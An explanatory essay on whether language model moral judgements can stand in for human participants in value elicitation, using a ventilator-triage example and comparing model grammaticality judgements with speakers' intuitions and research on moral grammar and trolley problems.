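# Whether language model moral judgements can serve as human moral data in value elicitation

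## What value elicitation collects and what a substitute would have to do

Value elicitation means collecting evidence about what people value or judge to be right, to guide a decision or the design of a system. Governments, hospitals and companies do this through surveys, interviews, experiments and public deliberations. Much of this evidence consists of moral judgements, which are verdicts that an act, a person or a rule is right, wrong, permissible, good or bad. People reach some of these judgements through argument. Others, called moral intuitions, come to mind without conscious inference from a principle, as when someone hears of a cat tortured for fun and immediately finds it wrong.

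Researchers now ask whether a language model could supply such judgements in people's place. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Developers usually add post-training, which is further training on instructions, ratings or written principles that shapes how the model answers. Base and post-trained models can give different verdicts. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short 2023 review, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues noted that the GPT models of the time overrepresented the views of liberal, higher-income and highly educated people, whereas some base models were closer to the views of moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Roman Catholic people.

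A language model is an attractive substitute because it can answer hundreds of questions, while people lose interest in long surveys. Dillion and colleagues suggested that researchers could try out dozens of half-formed ideas on a model before recruiting anyone. How much money a model saves depends on the method it replaces. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, paid their British respondents between £0.78 and £2.18 each, which comes to less than £1,200 for the 525 people in the final sample of their first survey. Deliberation costs far more. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker*, brought 47 Canadians together online for twelve hours over two days to discuss who should get intensive care in a pandemic, and needed eight expert presenters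 and sixteen facilitators. Using a model would also spare people an experience that some participants found unpleasant. The researchers saw participants try to escape the subject before they could face it.

### The last ventilator

As a running example, suppose a city's hospitals want to know whether residents think it is acceptable to give the last ventilator to the younger of two patients with equal chances of survival. The hospitals can survey 1,000 residents or ask a language model the question 1,000 times.

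Health authorities have had to settle this question, and their answers differ. Six American states made youth the first tiebreaker between patients with the same clinical priority, according to *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of public consultations by Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier (2023). New York State's guidelines, described in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, use a lottery when all the eligible patients are adults and no clinical evidence separates them.

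Public opinion is also hard to read, partly because small changes in the question affect the answers. In *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults, about 83% tossed a coin between patients with equal chances and no other stated differences. When age was mentioned, people in most of the consultations that Calderon Ramirez and colleagues reviewed leaned towards the younger patient. But in *How should ICU beds be allocated during a crisis?* (Dieteren, van Hulsen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 1,019 people in the Netherlands, respondents preferred that personal characteristics, including age, play no role.

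### Four things a model might replace

If the hospitals query the model, they might hope to replace the residents' average verdict, the spread of their verdicts, the principles behind the verdicts, or the residents' say in the decision. A model that replaces one of these well could still fail to replace another.

Suppose 1,000 residents rate the rule "the younger patient may have priority" from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (acceptable). Half answer 10 and half answer 90, so the average is 50. A model that always answers 50 would match the average without matching any resident's answer. If the hospitals relied on the model, they would conclude that the city is lukewarm about the rule and would be unprepared for anger from half of the residents.

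Real opinion on ventilators has roughly this shape. In *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022) polled representative samples of 1,000 people in each of Brazil, France, Japan and the United States. Participants rated five grounds for giving priority (prognosis, age, quality of life, and past or future work as a health carer) and two procedures that ignore them (a lottery and first come, first served). The researchers counted a ground as accepted when a participant rated it above both procedures. Of the 32 possible sets of accepted grounds, the most common in every country was none, chosen by between 23% and 35% of participants, and the next most common was all five, chosen by between 12% and 23%.

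Asking a model 1,000 times does not by itself recover a spread like that. Its answers may vary, but the variation comes from one system and need not resemble the differences among residents. For this reason, Dillion and colleagues held that any given model can act as only a single participant, even though the ratings of the model they tested, GPT-3.5, tracked average human ratings almost perfectly. Researchers can simulate a varied sample by instructing a model to answer as a 70-year-old widow or a 25-year-old nurse, but they also warned that mismatches with particular groups can persist. More recent studies still find mismatches. A 2025 experiment with 52 models on dilemmas for self-driving cars, summarised in MINT's review *Language Model Moral Competence*, found that models tend to turn moderate human preferences into extreme ones. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares model decisions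 with the values of native speakers of several languages and reports only sparse and inconsistent correspondence.

Suppose 600 residents approve of priority for the younger patient, 400 do not, and the model's answers also divide in that proportion. The hospitals still do not know why anyone approves, and they need the reasons to decide about patients who do not fit the question. Some of the Canadian participants favoured the young because of what the protocols call the life cycle. On this view, a person who has yet to live through the later stages of life has a claim that someone who has already lived through them lacks. Others appealed to age as such. Both principles favour a patient of 25 over a patient of 70. They give different verdicts on a patient of 39 and a patient of 40, and one Quebec participant raised that pair as an objection to using age alone. A third principle, saving the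 most years of life, would count against the younger patient if she had an unrelated illness that left her two years to live.

The British survey shows that people can agree on a verdict for different reasons. When Chan and colleagues asked people to name features of a patient that doctors should consider, 81% named age. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably helped bring it to mind. But 64% of the explanations pointed to medical considerations such as life expectancy, quality of life and prospect of recovery, so many respondents may have been using age as a proxy for these. The hospitals' question stipulates that the two patients have equal chances. A respondent who cared about age only as a sign of who would recover would then have no reason to choose by age, and might well prefer a coin toss. A model that had learned "the public thinks age matters" would mispredict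 her answer.

Asking a model for its principles may not reveal the ones behind its verdicts. In a 2024 experiment that MINT also reviews, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave fairly consistent answers within a questionnaire about abstract values and within a set of concrete cases, but their questionnaire answers hardly predicted their answers to the cases. Human respondents showed a clearer but still modest link. Both models are now old, so the result cannot be applied to current ones without a new test, but it is a reason to check a model's stated principles against its verdicts before relying on either.

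Elicitation also gives residents a say in the decision. A model that predicted every resident's verdict and reasons would supply the same information, but the city would still have consulted nobody. Taking part also gives people the chance to change their minds. Some of the Canadians had found it unthinkable to draw lots for a bed, but after a week's reflection and an afternoon of discussion they thought a lottery was the fairest method. An accurate forecast of their opinions on the first day would have missed this change.

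People also distinguish between having an opinion and having a say. The Dutch respondents gave their views on eighteen possible criteria, but only 12% favoured a role for the public in drawing up the guidelines. By comparison, 55% supported a role for physicians and 51% for expert committees, while about a fifth backed none of the proposed decision-makers. Dieteren and colleagues interpret many of this last group as protesting against the shortage of beds itself. A hospital board could therefore learn exactly what residents think about age and still be wrong about who they think should decide.

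All four of these differ from the question of what is in fact right. The British Medical Association's guideline ruled out age as a basis for the decision, while four in five people in the British survey said it was relevant. The disagreement does not show who is mistaken, and Chan and colleagues declined to draw normative conclusions directly from their figures. Awad and colleagues similarly argue that the public knows less than the experts about feasibility and ethics, and that public preferences are useful chiefly for making a policy legitimate. Officials can use them to see which rules will need an especially strong justification, and to break a tie when experts see merit in two options. If a model's verdict on the ventilator were wiser than the residents' verdict, the model would give better advice but would measure the residents' views less accurately.

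### A method built on intuitions

Surveys like these use people's answers with little filtering. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose a more selective method in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*. They want AI systems to respect a limited set of reliable moral intuitions. They designed the method for choosing the values of AI systems, but the hospitals could also use it.

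The proposal collects moral intuitions rather than personal preferences, on the grounds that preferences can be irrational and are hard to combine. It defines a moral intuition more narrowly than usual, as a judgement that has moral content, is automatic (fast, effortless and involuntary), and is strong, meaning held with more confidence than a guess. The judgements must be automatic so that anyone can contribute without training in ethics. They must be strong because confident judgements tend to stay stable over time, which suggests that they reflect a person's core values. They must have moral content because, Cecchini and colleagues argue, people who take up a moral point of view tend towards cooperative solutions. This argument relies heavily on the theory that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation.

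The intuitions may be about anything from a single case to an abstract principle, and no level takes priority. People agree more on general principles than on cases, but the principles are vague, and verdicts on cases show what they mean in practice. The hospitals would therefore want to hear both a resident's principle, such as "every life counts equally", and how the same resident feels about the patients of 25 and 70.

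Filtering begins with the design of the study. Cecchini and colleagues prefer controlled experiments to online surveys, and they list countermeasures for particular biases. Drawing attention to how a problem is framed weakens the effect of the framing. Telling people that a question is controversial, or inviting them to consider the opposite answer, reduces overconfidence. Researchers can counter hindsight bias by describing other ways events might have turned out. They can counter social prejudice by showing images that contradict a stereotype, such as pictures of admired African Americans. For the ventilator question, the equivalent might be pictures of vigorous and admired old people. To tell an intuition from a guess, researchers can measure emotional arousal or ask how right the answer feels.

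The proposal is most open to objection here, because researchers must decide what counts as a bias before they can remove it. Its proponents recognise this difficulty. They answer that no way of presenting a moral problem is wholly neutral, and that it is better to rely on the established norms of liberal democracy and science than on arbitrary ones. That answer is reasonable for racial prejudice but helps less with allocating ventilators. Many of the Canadian participants defended priority for the young as fairness between generations, while others called it unfair. A researcher who treats this preference as a prejudice against the old, and tries to weaken it before measuring people's views, has already partly answered the hospitals' question for them.

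Researchers then look for reasons that could justify the surviving intuitions. They connect verdicts on cases with general principles and have colleagues criticise the resulting arguments, since people judge other people's arguments more accurately than their own. Some disagreement will remain. Cecchini and colleagues call a disagreement a "reasonable intuition conflict" when two intuitions favour opposing views of how to cooperate, both are demonstrably free of bias, and compelling reasons support both. Their examples include the dispute between people who want driverless technology to improve public transport and people who value it for the freedom of the private car. Moral inquiry ends there and leaves the choice to public discussion and politics, which may settle it differently in different places. The life cycle and the lottery look like a conflict of this kind.

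A model that reproduced the average of a raw survey would be of little use in such a procedure. The procedure requires filtered judgements that still reflect people's disagreements, because the political stage has to work on those disagreements. It is also unclear what would count as an automatic or strongly held judgement in a language model. A model can generate text saying that an answer feels right, but researchers would have to show that this text indicates anything like a person's confidence.

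### The contrast with language

How far a model could substitute for people depends in part on what sort of thing a moral intuition is, and whether it resembles a linguistic intuition. A linguistic intuition is a speaker's immediate judgement that a sentence is acceptable, odd or ambiguous, as when English speakers notice at once that "she gave to him it" is odd. On one view, linguistic intuitions are productive, since speakers can judge any number of sentences they have never met, and normative, since the judgements can be correct or incorrect. Moral intuitions, on the same view, are variable and culturally acquired.

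Both halves of the contrast can be disputed. In *Is morality innate*, Prinz supports the description of morality. He argues that morality is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes, and that it varies considerably more than believers in an inborn moral faculty suggest. *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010) sets out the rival hypothesis that a small set of implicit rules lies behind an apparently unbounded capacity for moral judgement, which would make moral intuitions productive too. Morality could also be variable and learned and still be productive, as English is. If residents' verdicts about ventilators come from a few tacit rules, a model that had learned those rules from text might extend them to patients no survey has described. If the rules differ with upbringing, the model would also need to have learned the rules of the right community.

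## Why speakers' intuitions are evidence about a language, and whether model judgements are too

Linguists have long treated speakers' intuitions about their language as scientific data. To describe English, they ask English speakers which sentences sound right. Speakers accept "There are three green books on the table" but reject "There are green three books on the table". These responses are called acceptability judgements. In *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, Gross credits their central place in the field largely to Noam Chomsky, who wanted to explain the mental system behind the sentences people produce, which many earlier linguists had only catalogued.

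The most useful judgements compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one feature. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ only in the form of one verb, so if speakers accept the first and reject the second, the reason must be how the verb agrees with its subject.

Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" illustrates the productivity of these intuitions. Nobody had much reason to say it before he wrote it, yet English speakers hear it as grammatical, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" strikes them as a jumble. "Every child have studied" illustrates normativity, because it breaks a rule of standard English whatever the speaker intended.

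People do not always keep to the standard. They often produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", because a plural noun comes just before the verb. Linguists explain such slips by distinguishing competence, the underlying system of knowledge, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Fatigue, distraction and limits of memory can distort performance, both when people speak and when they judge sentences. "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" obeys the rules of English on the usual analysis. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Most people reject it, probably because they cannot hold three unfinished clauses in mind.

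### From a verdict to its cause

The main argument for using intuitions as data is that a speaker's competence in her language is one cause of her judgements about sentences. Her memory, her sense of style and the plausibility of what a sentence describes also affect these judgements. The linguist varies the sentences in ways that hold these other causes steady, then infers what the speaker's competence must be like to produce the remaining pattern. The judgements are relevant to the linguist's theory because it describes this competence.

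A speaker does not need to know why a sentence sounds wrong for her judgement to be evidence. Gross compares linguistics with the science of vision, where a subject might report which of two displays seems to contain more dots. The subject has no insight into how her visual system works, but scientists can use her reports to find out.

Collections of texts cannot easily replace speakers' judgements. An acceptable sentence may be missing from a collection because it is complicated or because nobody had occasion to write it. A sentence's absence is therefore weak evidence that a rule forbids it, weaker than a speaker's rejection. A base model has a similar limitation, since it learns mostly from what people wrote and much less from what they would have refused to write.

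### Objections to the method

Many judgements in linguistics papers are the writer's own, and a linguist with a theory to defend may judge sentences the way the theory predicts. Gross reports that Sprouse and Almeida gave 469 examples from a syntax textbook to 440 people without training in linguistics, and 98% of the textbook's verdicts held up. In a later study with Schütze, they tested a random sample of 300 judgements from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 95% held up. If linguists' theories often biased their judgements, ordinary speakers should often have preferred the sentence that the linguist rejected, but they did so in only 1% to 2% of cases. Most of this work concerns English, so it offers less reassurance about languages with few linguists to check each other's examples.

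Another objection is that many sentences are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Acceptability comes in degrees, and linguists disagree about whether grammar does too or whether the degrees come from memory and other influences. Larger experiments can show whether a middling average reflects general uncertainty or a split between groups. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the answers of 80 people and found such a split. Some participants rejected "themselves" as a word for one person, while others accepted it. The earlier researchers had marked those sentences as ungrammatical and attributed the acceptances to limits of performance. Hu and colleagues argue that the two groups speak slightly different varieties of English. An average would hide this difference, much as an average rating of 50 would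 hide a city's division over the ventilator rule.

The philosopher Michael Devitt raises a deeper objection. He thinks linguistics studies a language's sentences rather than speakers' minds, and that sentences get their properties from conventions among speakers. On his account, an intuition is an opinion a speaker forms after years of immersion in the language, just as someone living in a forest comes to know its plants and animals. Such opinions are fairly reliable but can be mistaken.

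Moltmann, in *Philosophical and Linguistic Intuitions and the Core-Periphery Distinction*, replies that linguistic intuitions are not beliefs. They show directly that a person possesses a language, and the person cannot withdraw them after hearing an argument. An argument might change someone's belief about grammar, but "Every child have studied" would still sound wrong to them. This is persuasive for clear cases but less so for difficult ones. Moltmann accepts that in difficult cases people sharpen their intuitions by practice and by comparing them with other speakers', and their opinions could influence the intuitions as they do so.

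The causal argument is also compatible with mistaken judgements. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many speakers until they try to say what it means. Linguists call such cases grammatical illusions and explain them by how people process sentences, so a misleading verdict is still evidence about performance. Even if Devitt is right, speakers are still well-informed sources on their own language.

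### Correctness and authority

The word "normative" can describe two facts about language. A sentence is correct or incorrect by the standard of a language, and speakers' judgements have authority about what that standard is. A student in Finland who has memorised an English grammar book might mark sentences more accurately than most people in Leeds, and her marks are right or wrong by the same standard as theirs. But if people in England gradually come to accept a construction that the book forbids, both the book and her marks will be out of date.

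Speaker authority is the special weight that speakers' judgements have as evidence because their own competence and practice help determine what is correct in their language. Chomsky would explain this weight by saying that speakers' competence is what linguistics studies, while Devitt would say that speakers maintain the conventions that make a sentence correct. On either view, an individual speaker can still be wrong, for example because they are tired or misread the sentence. But when many speakers consistently accept "themselves" for one person, a researcher who had marked it as wrong has reason to change the marking. A model might judge English accurately without having this authority, and whether it could also have the authority is a separate question.

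Children in Oslo learn Norwegian from the people around them and children in Leeds learn English, so the two groups grow up with different intuitions, and linguists treat each group as an authority on its own language. Moral intuitions also vary and are learned from a community. This does not disqualify them as data, but researchers must say whose morality they are describing. The hospitals, for example, should not rely on the residents of another city unless they have evidence that the two populations agree. Variation also does not settle whether anything as systematic as a grammar lies behind a community's moral verdicts.

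### Eighty sentences

The causal argument does not transfer directly to language models. A model's judgement about a sentence results from its training, so it is evidence about what that model has learned. It becomes evidence about English speakers only if researchers can show that it predicts what speakers would say.

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada ran a test of this kind, which they describe again in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). They asked 80 people and three OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5) whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. People did better, especially at recognising ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to answer "yes" whether or not the sentence was grammatical, and they often changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question.

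Hu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same materials. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and they measured these probabilities instead of asking the models for answers. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and they counted a success whenever the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The two GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on every construction except nested clauses like those about the rat, the cat and the dog. People also did badly on those, with 47% correct. People also accepted a sentence more the more probable it was relative to its partner, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

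The researchers also repeated the original question in the exact wording people had seen. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by the original marking, but the two GPT-3 models still answered at close to chance, even though they did almost perfectly when researchers measured their probabilities instead of asking them.

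### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy explain in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations* that a question tests both whether a model has learned a distinction and whether it can report that distinction in an answer. To find out what a model has learned about verbs, researchers can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. They can also quote those words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. An ideal model would give the same probabilities either way, but training does not guarantee this. In six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, measuring the probabilities directly generally worked as well as questioning or better. The results of the two methods also tended to differ more as the question became less like plain word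 prediction.

This did not satisfy Leivada and colleagues, who point out that people can judge a sentence on its own, while the models were given two to compare. They argue that if probability indicates grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the data from the two GPT-3 models, the best cut-off sorted only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly, and in 13 other models the figures ranged from 55% to 61%. They suggest that the models may assign higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair simply because sentences like it are more common in the training text. They also object to how Hu and colleagues scored some of the prompted answers. For example, one model was supposed to reply "C" for "correct", and its answer "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" was counted as right.

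Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a theory of why pairs work and cut-offs fail. They suppose that a writer starts with a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly and occasionally with an error. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where m is a message, g records whether the writer expressed it grammatically, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to say such a thing.

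In a good minimal pair, both sentences express almost the same message, so the message's probability, P(m), cancels out when researchers compare them, leaving only the effect of the error. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could make at that point, the grammatical sentence is roughly K/ε times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

Suppose that K/ε is 1,000. A botched sentence about something people say one time in a million then has a probability of about one in a billion. A flawless sentence about something people say one time in a trillion has a probability of about one in a trillion, so no probability cut-off could classify both correctly. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

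Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Its predictions held, including that probability would poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that do not form pairs. The lack of a reliable probability cut-off therefore does not show that a model lacks the distinction. But the critics are right that nobody can judge from probability alone whether a particular sentence is acceptable. The hospitals would face the same difficulty if they tried to read moral verdicts off a model's probabilities. A model might give "Doctors should save the young" a higher probability than "Doctors should draw lots" because people write such sentences more often, regardless of who they think should get ventilators.

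Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a simple classifier to tell the intact sentences from the damaged ones, using only the numbers that a base model computes internally as it processes a sentence. When tested on English sentences that linguists had marked as good or bad, the classifier separated the two better than the model's probabilities did, even when the sentences did not come in pairs.

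*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that the models it examines give grammatical sentences higher probability, on average, than their ungrammatical partners. But Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the classifier's scores and the probabilities, so the classifier does not seem to have been simply detecting probability. It was also worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it responds more to grammar than to plausibility.

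The method also worked to some extent in languages the researchers had not trained it on. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers used the model's probabilities. In Russian, the figures were 65% and 47%, where chance is 50%. A model can thus contain information about grammaticality that its probabilities reflect poorly, although 65% would be a weak basis for describing Russian.

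### Larger comparisons with people

Companies often do not let outsiders see a model's probabilities or internal states, so many researchers can only ask the model for its judgements. The largest early comparison of such answers with human judgements is *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024; journal version 2025). It covers 148 grammatical contrasts, using 2,355 sentences that Sprouse and his co-workers had already asked ordinary speakers to judge. Qiu and colleagues told an early version of ChatGPT to act as a linguist and collected 50 answers for each item.

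On a seven-point scale, the model's average ratings correlated with ordinary speakers' ratings at 0.72. When choosing the better sentence in a pair, the model agreed with the linguists on 89% of the contrasts, compared with 91% for ordinary speakers. But its correlation with ordinary speakers across individual pairs was only 0.39. In some pairs, more than 90% of people chose one sentence and the model chose the other more than 90% of the time. For example, it chose "Who asked who the hell out?" over "Who the hell asked who out?" The researchers found no pattern in these failures, so a linguist relying on the model would not have known which answers to check.

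Performance can also fall sharply from one language to another. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated English questions such as "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" and their ungrammatical variants without error. On questions built like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", its ratings matched the expected ones for 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones. The expected ratings came from linguistic theory, not from a panel of speakers. This limits what the scores can show about whether models can substitute for speakers, because a model that agreed with actual speakers would score lower wherever the theory was wrong about them.

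*Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) tested five models on the same 148 contrasts, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu and Reiter grouped the contrasts by type and compared the whole spread of scores as well as the averages. People typically chose the linguists' preferred sentence about 93% of the time, with considerable differences between items. GPT-4o and Claude chose it almost every time on many items, which made them more accurate than people but less like them. Liu and Reiter also calculated how far each model's scores would have to move to match the spread of people's scores. This distance was 0.019 for Llama and 0.042 for Claude. Shorter instructions that treated the models as ordinary participants changed little, though Claude's scores moved slightly further from people's.

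Liu and Reiter count any distance up to 0.05 as high similarity, so all five models pass. But the measure compares only the shapes of the two spreads. A model could score well while doing badly on different sentences than people do, and to some extent this happened. People had the most trouble with ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words the listener can supply, while the models had the most trouble with binding, the rules that connect a word like "himself" to a person. In "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself", "himself" is correct because Jack is the one seeking permission. The models did badly on such sentences, perhaps because "Sally" is closer to the pronoun and "herself" seems to fit. Across individual items, correlations with people were moderate, between 0.46 and 0.58 for Llama, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

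A model with a near-perfect score can give a linguist a quick second opinion on whether a sentence is standard English. But the score is a defect if she wants to know how English speakers respond, because a model that almost always picks the approved sentence cannot show her where speakers hesitate or disagree.

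## How far moral intuitions resemble linguistic ones

The linguistic analogy is the hypothesis that people's moral judgements depend on tacit rules, as their linguistic judgements do. Several philosophers and psychologists have defended it.

### From Rawls to moral grammar

The philosopher John Rawls introduced the analogy in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he compared describing people's sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. A linguist looks for principles that sort sentences as the speaker sorts them, and those principles go far beyond the rules the speaker learned at school. Rawls expected the same of morality, and saw no reason to assume that familiar common-sense precepts could adequately describe anyone's sense of justice.

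Rawls did little more with the idea. Hauser, Young and Cushman point out in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* that it is missing from his late book *Justice as Fairness*. Gilbert Harman defended a version of the analogy in 1977 and later suggested that a particular moral principle might be built into people as part of a "universal moral grammar". Susan Dwyer used the analogy to ask how young children come to know more about morality than adults teach them. John Mikhail developed it in the most detail, in the article *Universal moral grammar* (2007) and the book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

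Hauser and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the analogy from a weak one. In the strong version, people have a mental faculty dedicated to morality, with inborn principles that each culture adjusts. In the weak version, linguistics is only a source of good questions about morality. Even the strong version allows upbringing to influence moral judgement, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* presents the programme as a hybrid of innate and cultural factors.

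### The argument for tacit rules

Mikhail's main argument starts from what people can do and infers what their minds must contain:

1. People can judge indefinitely many actions that they have never come across before.
2. A finite mind cannot store a separate verdict for each of them.
3. People must therefore have rules that produce a verdict from the features of an action.
4. People often cannot state rules that would produce their verdicts.
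5. At least some of the rules must therefore be tacit.

The first part of the argument is old. Mikhail (2011), in *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, quotes David Hume, who thought people have too many duties for nature to have given them a separate feeling about each. Cases that support the first premise are easy to find. For example, if a nurse took a ventilator from a convicted murderer and gave it to the man he had tried to kill the week before, many people would have an opinion at once, even though most have never considered such a case.

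Hauser and colleagues explain this ability by comparing actions with sentences. "John kisses Mary" and "Mary kisses John" contain the same words but mean different things, because the names switch roles. Similarly, people judge a mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason very differently from a three-year-old who hits his mother for no reason. A rule that refers to agents, intentions, actions and harms can cover both cases and any number of others.

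The weakest step in the analogy is the inference that people must use moral rules because they can judge an unlimited number of cases. Prinz, in a commentary published with the chapter by Hauser and colleagues, suggests that people may instead compare an action with a typical example, such as a typical murder, and condemn it less strongly the less it resembles that example. This would also let them judge unfamiliar cases. He adds that the ability to combine agents, intentions and harms is part of understanding actions in general. Psychopaths can recognise that one person is deliberately hurting another, though they seem to have difficulty understanding moral rules.

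Hauser and colleagues accept that other mental systems supply these descriptions of actions, and claim only that a moral faculty combines them to reach a verdict. Moral judgement could be productive on either account, but the predictions differ. If people compare cases with typical examples, their disapproval should fade gradually as the cases become less typical. If they follow a rule, a small change in the structure of an action should sometimes reverse the verdict, even when everything else stays the same.

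### Ned and Oscar

The best-known attempts to find such reversals use trolley problems, imaginary cases in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by an act that kills one. In two of Hauser and colleagues' cases, a trolley is heading towards five men who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main track before reaching the men. The detour will save them only if something on the loop slows the trolley. In the first case, the bystander is Ned, and a heavy man is standing on the loop. In the second, the bystander is Oscar, and a man is standing in front of a heavy object on the loop. In both cases, throwing the switch saves the five men and kills the man on the loop.

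Mikhail proposes that people approach such cases as intuitive lawyers who have tacit knowledge of two legal rules. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful contact with someone who has not consented. Under the principle of double effect, an otherwise prohibited act that has both good and bad effects may be permissible if the person intends only the good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad, and there is no better alternative.

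To apply these rules, people first have to sort the events into the bystander's end, his means to that end, and the side effects:

| | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| End | The five men escape | The five men escape |
| Means | He throws the switch, the trolley hits the man, and the trolley slows | He throws the switch, the trolley hits the object, and the trolley slows |
| Side effects | The man dies | The trolley hits the man, and the man dies |

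The ban on battery applies to both acts, since each bystander knows that the trolley will hit a man who has not agreed to it. Both acts also meet two of the conditions for being excused by double effect, because saving five lives outweighs losing one and the only alternative is to let the five die. But Ned's plan depends on hitting the man, since without him the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five. Oscar's plan would work just as well without the man, because the object would still stop the trolley. The rules therefore condemn Ned's act, because he intends the battery as a means, and permit Oscar's, because he only foresees it.

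The analysis depends on counting the collision, and not just the death, as a harm. Neither bystander needs the man to die, so a rule that forbade only intended killing would treat both cases alike.

Hauser and colleagues asked visitors to a website about these cases and two better-known ones. In one of the better-known cases, a passenger called Denise can turn the trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, Frank can stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The two rules permit Denise's act and forbid Frank's. The first set of results came from about 5,000 people, mostly in English-speaking countries. The researchers used only the first dilemma each person answered, so that nobody could adjust an answer to fit an earlier one.

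| Case | Contact with the victim | Verdict under the two rules | People who found it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the trolley | Side effect | Permissible | 89% |
| Oscar uses the object | Side effect | Permissible | 72% |
| Ned uses the man | Means | Impermissible | 55% |
| Frank pushes the man | Means | Impermissible | 11% |

The percentages fall in the order the rules suggest, but the rules explain the cases of Denise and Frank much better than those of Ned and Oscar. Someone who follows the rules would approve of Oscar's act and condemn Ned's. If the groups who saw the two cases were alike, between 17% and 45% of people hold that pair of views, because approval was 17 points higher for Oscar and only 45% condemned Ned's act. So more than half of the respondents do not fit the analysis. For Denise and Frank, the same reasoning shows that at least 78% of people hold the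 predicted pair of views.

Agreement here is much weaker than linguists find on ordinary points of grammar, where speakers hardly ever prefer the sentence that the linguist rejected. A defender of moral grammar could compare Ned's case with the use of "themselves" for one person, which some speakers accept and others reject. Perhaps people have slightly different moral grammars, or perhaps the loop confuses them and distorts their performance. Either explanation could be right, but researchers would need separate evidence for it, since otherwise they could explain away any split the same way.

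Prinz also proposes an explanation of the four results that doesn't rely on tacit legal rules. People have learned that killing is wrong and that they should help others, and their feelings about killing are usually stronger. Frank's act is a vivid and typical killing, so the feeling against it prevails. Denise's act is less typical. Ned has to want the trolley to crush someone, which makes his act more violent to imagine than Oscar's. Prinz calls these explanations tentative, and they could fit many possible results. But they predict that people's verdicts will change if researchers make one option more vivid or emotional.

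Hauser and colleagues report preliminary evidence that emotion matters in some cases. With other researchers, they tested six patients who had damage to frontal areas of the brain involved in social emotions. The patients gave normal verdicts on several dilemmas but were unusually willing to approve of highly unpleasant acts that involved personal contact and saved more people. On the strongest version of the theory, emotion follows moral judgement rather than causing it, so these patients should have judged normally in every case. The sample is small, but the result counts against that version.

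### Verdicts without reasons

The argument for tacit rules also requires that people often cannot state the rules behind their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues tested this by asking people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They accepted any explanation that named a real difference between the cases and said it mattered. Only 30% of people gave such an explanation for Denise and Frank, and 13% did for Ned and Oscar. Some cited a gut feeling. Others counted lives in one case and said killing is wrong in the other, without explaining why they had switched.

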